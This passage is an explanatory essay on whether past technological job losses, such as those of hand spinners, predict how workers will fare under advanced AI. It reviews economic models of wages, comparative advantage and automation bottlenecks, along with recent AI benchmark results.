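The new jobs were also in different places, since factories clustered near rivers and later in towns. Factory pay in the 1790s was probably about twice what hand spinners had typically earned, but a mother in Suffolk could not easily take a job in a Lancashire mill.

Schneider compared surveys from around 1770 with parish replies to an official inquiry into poor relief in 1834. More than 40% of the places in both sources had spinning around 1770, but none reported any in 1834. Half reported little or irregular work for women. Demand for farm labour had also fallen in some areas, so spinning machines did not cause all of this shortage of work. Parishes may also have stressed hardship because the inquiry was about poverty, but many mentioned the loss of spinning without being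 asked.

Schneider suggests several reasons why historians overlooked the spinners. Few records of women's work survive, there were no unemployment statistics, and some scholars assumed that women had chosen to leave paid work. A woman who lost her spinning income often became dependent on her husband or father, so outsiders might not have noticed that she was unemployed.

This creates a selection problem. Suppose 100 skills lose their value and 40 of them have a well-paid successor. If people remember 80% of those 40 but only 20% of the other 60, they remember 32 skills with a successor and 12 without. Nearly three-quarters of the skills they remember then have a well-paid successor, although only 40% of the lost skills did. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, argue that simplistic histories have made past technological shocks look too benign.

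Successors are also easy to find in hindsight. Suppose a lost skill has ten related occupations, and each independently has an even chance of gaining value over the next 50 years for reasons unrelated to the lost skill. The chance that at least one gains is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, so a historian will almost always find an apparent successor. Testing the replacement story would require naming the likely successor before knowing which occupation did well.

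Large datasets can have the same bias. Hassan and colleagues' earlier draft counted a technology only if at least 100 patents mentioned it, mentions then doubled within five years, and Wikipedia had a related entry. Those rules suit a study of influential technologies, but they leave out inventions that destroyed a local trade and then disappeared.

### What a fair sample would look like

A fair sample would begin with a list of skills that people used at some date, chosen without regard to what later happened to them. The list would include unpaid and part-time work, since a list of full-time occupations would miss most hand spinners. Researchers would then follow the skills and the people who had them for several decades, including people who left paid work.

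They would also need to look inside jobs that still exist. The American Economic Association reports that job advertisements for cashiers mentioned routine cognitive tasks 4.3 times per 1,000 words in the 1950s and only 1.4 times in the 1990s. Barcode scanners seem to have replaced much of this work. According to a Bureau of Labor Statistics summary of the research behind these figures, more change happened within jobs than through shifts between them. A list of vanished occupations would therefore miss many of the skills that people stopped using.

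No one seems to have built such a sample for skills, although several studies provide parts of one. Liu and colleagues cover American occupations over more than a century without choosing them by outcome. But they used a language model to reconstruct what workers did in each decade, and their results for 1880 to 1920 are unreliable because the census changed how it defined occupations. Edin and colleagues follow individuals and include people whose occupations did not decline, but they cover only one generation and cannot tell which skills each person used.

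Job advertisements record skills in more detail. *The Evolution of Work in the United States*, by Atalay and co-authors, uses them to trace tasks and job titles that appeared or disappeared between 1950 and 2000. *Emerging and Disappearing Work, Thriving and Declining Firms* (Atalay and Sarada, 2019) classifies job titles as emerging or disappearing and finds that emerging work required more skill. But advertisements do not show what happened to the people whose work disappeared. They also miss jobs that employers filled by word of mouth, as the researchers acknowledge in an article for RIETI, a Japanese research institute.

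Schneider and a colleague, Jonathan Jayes, are now looking for more cases. Schneider says that most new technologies have not caused disruption on the scale of the spinning machines, but that he and Jayes have found other notable examples of machines replacing workers, some of which led to long-term unemployment.

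## Whether the precedents hold for advanced AI

People often expect workers to find new, valued work after AI takes over their old tasks, because workers did so in episodes like these. The record is encouraging for employment as a whole. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, recalled that David Ricardo came to fear in the 1820s that machines would leave workers unemployed. Machines did take over most of the jobs of Ricardo's day, yet in 2026 the share of people in their prime working years who had a job was near its record high.

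People tend to remember the skills that had well-paid successors, which is one problem with inferring from past cases that new work will replace the old. The inference also assumes that the new tasks will be ones that machines cannot yet do. Earlier machines each did only one kind of thing, so people had time to learn new work and earn money from it. A printing press could not lecture on astronomy, for example, and a telephone switch could not type a letter. Advanced AI, meaning AI systems able to do most intellectual work at least as well as a human professional, might learn the new tasks too.

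Korinek and Suh (2024) argue in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that new jobs mostly rearrange old activities. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems, did not exist a few years ago, but it consists of things people have long done: deciding what they want, writing a request, judging the result and choosing whether to try again. If machines can do every small step, a job is not safe just because it is new. This fits Autor and colleagues' finding that most new work is new expertise within existing activities. Still, a new combination of familiar steps may require knowledge that nobody has written down yet, which could give people an early advantage.

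The past also has no clear example of complete automation. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI who took part in the same interview, pointed out that even highly automated products depend on people earlier in the supply chain. In American computer and electronics manufacturing, workers still receive about half of the income earned along the whole supply chain.

### What people can charge once AI can do the work

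Suppose AI can produce a report for $5 of computing, and a person needs two hours to write one that is just as good. Nobody will pay the person more than $5, so he or she can earn at most $2.50 an hour from reports. As with the page that a machine could copy for one cent, the cost of the machine's work sets the limit:

maximum pay per report = computing needed per report × price of computing

The price of computing depends on what else it could be used for. Suppose the $5 report comes from a data centre that can write 1,000 reports an hour and rents for $5,000 an hour. If drug design becomes so valuable that the data centre could earn $100,000 an hour from it instead, each report costs the owner $100 in lost income. A person who takes two hours to write a report can then charge up to $100 for it, or $50 an hour. If companies build so many data centres that an hour on one is worth only $500,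 the limit falls to 50 cents a report, or 25 cents an hour.

The example also illustrates Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. The data centre is faster than the person at both tasks, but it gives up a hundredth of a drug design for every report it writes. If the person could design only one ten-thousandth of a drug in the two hours it takes them to write a report, they give up much less. The economy therefore produces most when the person writes reports and the data centre designs drugs.

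In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss this argument using a common comparison of people with ants. Even an AI as far above us as we are above ants would have other uses for its time, so it might gain by trading with us. But comparative advantage only determines who does which work, not whether the work pays enough to live on. The person in the example still has a comparative advantage in reports even when earning 25 cents an hour.

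Computing is currently scarce. Patel notes that renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more than it did three years ago, even though better chips are now available. Higher computing prices raise the limit on human pay, but software that does the same work with less computing lowers it. If the price of computing doubles while the computing needed for a report falls by 90%, the limit drops from $5 to $1.

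A person can charge more than $5 if the AI's report is not equivalent to theirs. Suppose the buyer needs an editor to spend half an hour checking the AI's report, at $60 an hour, but trusts the person's report without a check. The person can then charge up to $35. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of human checking will limit growth more than the cost of automation, because AI agents without enough oversight will produce work that only looks useful. The need for human checking protects people's pay only as long as AI cannot also do the checking. If another AI system can check the report reliably for $1, the person can charge no more than $6.

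### Steps that hold back the rest

As long as AI can do only part of a job, the rest may become more valuable. *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* (Todd, 2025) gives the example of American bank tellers. As cash machines spread, the number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for about two decades. Tellers spent less time counting money and more time talking to customers. Teller employment peaked in 2008 and has since declined, probably because of online banking.

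Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, production requires a fixed set of tasks, and plenty of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. They call the scarce tasks weak links. To see how much these matter, they imagine that machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while nothing else changes. Output then grows by this factor:

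output afterwards / output before = [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that went to those tasks beforehand, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, not between skilled and unskilled workers. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Intellectual work accounts for perhaps a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, making it unlimited would raise GDP by just under 20%. GDP would rise by 50% with σ at 0.5, and would reach 3.4 times its old level with σ at 0.75.

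Todd cites a much higher estimate from Epoch AI, which found that about a third of work tasks can be done remotely and that automating all of them would multiply GDP by two to ten. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, a doubling would require a σ of about 0.63 and a tenfold rise 0.85. Some of the difference may come from new investment, which the formula leaves out. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well an economy can work around what AI cannot do.

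In Jones and Tonetti's model, the long-run outcome depends on whether machines can ever do the last few tasks. If people must always do 5% of all tasks, nearly all income eventually goes to workers, because machines make everything else so plentiful that its price collapses, as with the water in Smith's puzzle. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. If machines learn to do every task, growth explodes and all income goes to the owners of capital. In an intermediate case, people's share of the tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and capital's share of income settles at about 36%.

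A model from Epoch AI that Todd describes gives a similar result. In it, average wages rise about tenfold and then crash in the late 2030s, when machines take over the last human tasks. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages keep rising indefinitely.

We would not be able to tell from rising wages which of these futures to expect. When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the historical pattern of automation, their three cases look almost the same for the next 75 years. Income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In a faster version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% a year by 2030, and incomes can become infinite around 2060, which mainly shows that the model is no longer realistic by then.

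These projections depend on an uncertain measure of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period. From its answers, they calculated that machines in American private business improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If tasks were automated half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the difference would be only 0.1 points. In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen sooner than Jones and Tonetti do, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest scenario.

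It is hard to predict which tasks people will keep doing. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers calculate extremely fast, but people still have to decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. But those decisions are also intellectual work, and AI may learn to make them. Physical work may take longer to automate. Jones and Tonetti mention rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if even one essential physical task cannot be automated, people will keep working no matter how much computing power there is.

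Having work does not guarantee good pay. If machines take over nine-tenths of all tasks, the people who used to do them will look for jobs in the remaining tenth. An electrician might earn a lot at first, but that premium would shrink as former accountants learned the trade. The models in which wages rise assume that demand for the remaining work grows enough to employ everyone who moves into it.

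### If machines can do every task

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens after the last bottleneck has gone. The paper assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do any useful work if it has enough computing, and that the supply of computing keeps growing without limit. For each kind of task,

work done = human labour + computing used / α

where α is the computing needed to replace one unit of human labour. Machines do physical tasks too, with computers controlling them.

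Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and live performance, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. In his account, AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may keep working alongside it.

Comparative advantage cannot keep any bottleneck task exclusively for people. Imagine that AI designed all the drugs and people produced all the energy. As computing grew, the economy could have more and more drugs, but its energy supply would be limited by the number of workers. Energy would become so valuable that owners of computing would start producing it as well. From then on, workers in energy could earn only what it cost AI to do the same work:

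wage = value of one unit of computing × computing needed to replace the worker

Workers who can do several tasks earn the most from the one that would take the most computing to do in their place. People doing supplementary work earn less than the computing needed to replace them would cost, since otherwise AI would do that work too. Wages therefore cannot rise with the economy, even in a job that AI never takes over.

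In Restrepo's model, workers as a group still earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they didn't, a representative group of workers could move to a place without AI, produce what they used to produce, and be better off. But almost all the growth goes to the owners of computing power. If total wages stayed at $10 trillion while output rose from $15 trillion to $1,000 trillion, workers' share would fall from 67% to 1%.

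Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. On those figures, existing computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, which helps explain why computing is still scarce. Restrepo also cites a theoretical estimate that computing could reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second in the distant future, which would make the capacity of all human brains combined insignificant. These comparisons are very rough because the tasks that are hard for brains differ from those that are hard for computers. Korinek and Suh note that a computer can add two numbers in one operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions.

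### When wages could collapse

Korinek and Suh's model pays more attention to the path from here to full automation. Tasks differ in how much computing they need, and machines can do more difficult ones each year. As this happens, the available machines are spread over more tasks and workers are crowded into fewer. Labour remains scarcer than capital only while

capital per worker > share of tasks automated / share not automated

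One unit of capital here can do as much of an automated task as one worker. With 10 units of capital per worker, labour loses its advantage once machines can do 10/11, or 91%, of tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by 85% before labour loses its advantage. Wages can therefore collapse while some tasks can still be done only by people.

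The table shows the four scenarios they simulate.

| Scenario | Tasks that machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of those remaining each year | Rise about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All of them within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All of them within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Sudden burst | Many within a few years, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover after about 9 years |

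If some tasks always remain for people, wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Under Korinek and Suh's assumptions about saving, productivity and other factors, wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18% a year, there is too little capital to keep labour scarce, and wages collapse.

After a collapse, workers earn only as much as they would without any machines. In the simulations, that is about 64% less than they earned at the start. Total output meanwhile grows by 18% a year, so people who own a lot of capital become very rich.

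This seems to contradict Restrepo's conclusion that total wages will not fall, but the two models have different starting points. Restrepo's economy before AGI uses only human skill, so workers who left for a place without AI would not need to take anything with them. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers start with plenty of machines and buildings, which make them far more productive. Once AI can use that capital in every task, workers have to compete with AI for it. Restrepo acknowledges that total wages can fall if production also needs other scarce resources, such as land.

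Korinek and Suh also consider what could change these results. If AI speeds up research, technology may improve so fast that wages start rising again even after a collapse. Limited supplies of minerals or energy could eventually lower wages even if some tasks always remained human. Governments could also reserve jobs such as judge and priest for people. Reserving enough jobs would keep wages growing, but the economy would eventually give up nearly all of its potential output.

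### Are workers like horses?

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to horses, which tractors had replaced on farms. Cheaper goods and a growing economy did not bring the horses' jobs back. Suppose feeding a horse costs $20 a day and a tractor can do the same work for $5. The horse can still pull a plough, but a farmer would pay at most $5 a day for its work, which is less than the cost of its feed.

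Comparative advantage did not help the horses, and it would not by itself help people whose work was worth less than the cost of living. People can learn many more kinds of work than horses could, but that helps only if machines cannot learn them as well. Unlike horses, people can also own property and vote, so they could have an income even if their labour were worth very little. The comparison with horses is therefore more useful for thinking about wages than living standards.

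Buyers may also care whether a person does the work, whereas hardly anyone cared whether a horse ploughed the field. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects this preference to create a "relational sector" that includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and crafts. As machines make other goods cheaper, people will have more money to spend in this sector. Imas cites research that attributes more than three-quarters of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes, and about a quarter to changes in relative prices.

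The limit on pay is higher if buyers prefer a person. Suppose an AI therapist costs $1 a session and a client would pay $40 more to see a human. The human therapist can then charge up to $41, and could still charge up to $40 if the AI became free.

Imas and a colleague tested this preference by asking people to bid for art prints. Telling bidders that a print was the only copy raised its value by 44% if a person had made it and by 21% if AI had been involved. This suggests people see AI art as less special, but art prints are an unusual product. Someone choosing a nurse or tutor may care more about skill and price than about having something nobody else has.

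Restrepo doubts that people will insist on a human. An AI therapist might know a client perfectly, never get tired, and be available at any hour. Few parents would refuse better medical care for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. Todd adds that most couples would prefer live musicians at their wedding, but many use recordings because they are much cheaper.

Trammell raises a different objection: machines will also produce things we have not thought of yet. A Mongolian economist in the Middle Ages might have predicted that once people had all the horses, yogurt and tents they wanted, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars, phones and thousands of other products, and the share of income that goes to singers is still tiny. Trammell thinks something similar will happen again, although he says it could go either way. If people tire of machine-made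 goods faster than new ones appear, more of their money will pay for work done by people.

Imas accepts that workers' total share of income may fall, but he claims the relational sector will still be a substantial part of the economy. In the United States, education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million people. But many of these jobs pay modestly because many people can do them, and buyers' preference for a human would not change that. If millions of former office workers moved into care work, wages there would rise only if spending on care grew faster than the number of carers.

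The table compares the assumptions behind these forecasts.

| Forecast | Can machines do every task? | Other important assumption | Result for workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, some tasks never automated | No | Tasks are poor substitutes for each other | Almost all income goes to labour, but growth slows |
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | No | Investment keeps up with automation | Wages keep rising |
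| Korinek and Suh, AGI scenarios | Yes | Technology does not otherwise improve | Wages collapse |
| Restrepo | Yes | Computing grows without limit, and only computing and skill are scarce | Total wages do not fall, but labour's share approaches zero |
| Imas | Nearly, except where buyers want a person | Richer people spend more on human services | Labour keeps a substantial share |
| Trammell | Nearly, except where buyers want a person | New machine-made goods keep appearing | Labour's share becomes very small |

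We cannot use historical wage data to determine which row is right, because machines have never been able to do nearly everything. Evidence about what AI can do now is more useful for judging the hidden premise.

### What AI could do by late 2026

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

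In the same month, Epoch AI reported a less impressive result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would. In hand grading against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also had trouble identifying the most important findings and preferred their own work to better work by people.

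The two results are compatible. A freelance project usually has a clear brief and a finished product that can be compared with another. Epoch's tasks required more judgement about what was worth doing, and Epoch judged the work by the standard it expects of its own staff. A model that does 82% of a task well can still leave a weak link that a person has to find and fix. Autor and Thompson's theory suggests that this person's expertise could become more valuable, as long as AI does not also learn to do the remaining part.

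Neither test directly measures whether AI can do kinds of work that do not exist yet. The freelance projects are all things clients were already buying. A closer test is ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI system in unfamiliar environments and measures how well it explores them and works out what to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Learning a puzzle is much simpler than learning a new profession, but the result makes it harder to argue that AI is good only at things it has seen before.

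### Learning faster than people can retrain

Even if AI eventually learns every new task, people could still benefit from new work if they learned it much earlier than AI did. Suppose someone gives up a $40,000 salary for two years to learn a skill that pays an extra $10,000 a year. Ignoring interest and fees, the training costs $80,000 and takes eight years of work to pay back, so the premium has to last until ten years after the training began. If AI learns the skill three years after the training began and the premium disappears, the person gets one year of higher pay and loses $70,000 overall.

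A two-month course would cost about $6,700 in lost pay and would pay for itself after another eight months. Short courses are therefore much safer when AI is improving quickly, and Todd advises people to avoid long training periods. But a skill that takes two months to learn rarely stays scarce, because other people can learn it just as quickly.

Many of the well-paid skills in the earlier cases, such as court reporting and knowledge of London's streets, took years to acquire. By comparison, the rise in the best score on the Remote Labor Index took just over a year. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Once one copy of a model has learned a skill, every other copy can have it too, whereas each person has to learn it separately.

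People may keep their lead over AI for longer in work that leaves few records or has no clear measure of success. Todd points out that AI learns most easily from large amounts of data or from tasks with answers a computer can check. Starting a company or directing an unusual research project offers neither. New work often lacks both at first, before anyone has written a manual for it. But if people do the new work on computers, their employers can record each step and use the records to train AI. The people who pioneer a speciality may therefore help shorten the period when it pays well.

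Companies also take time to put new AI capabilities to use. In some American cities, telephone operators kept their jobs for decades after mechanical switches became available. Todd estimates that replacing all manual workers would take about a billion robots, while millions are being made. A shortage of computing power could also slow the automation of office work, because companies would use the available computing power for their most valuable tasks first.

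In Restrepo's model, the effect on workers depends on what delays automation. If computing is the main constraint, AI takes over tasks gradually as more data centres open, and workers have time to move to other work. If computing is plentiful but a task can't be automated without a better algorithm, companies can automate it as soon as someone finds that algorithm. A worker's pay can then fall suddenly when AI learns to do the last valuable thing he or she knows how to do. Students who started computer science degrees in 2021 saw the job they were training for change within four years. ChatGPT appeared in their second year, and companies were employing fewer young programmers by the time they graduated, though it is still uncertain how much of that decline AI caused.
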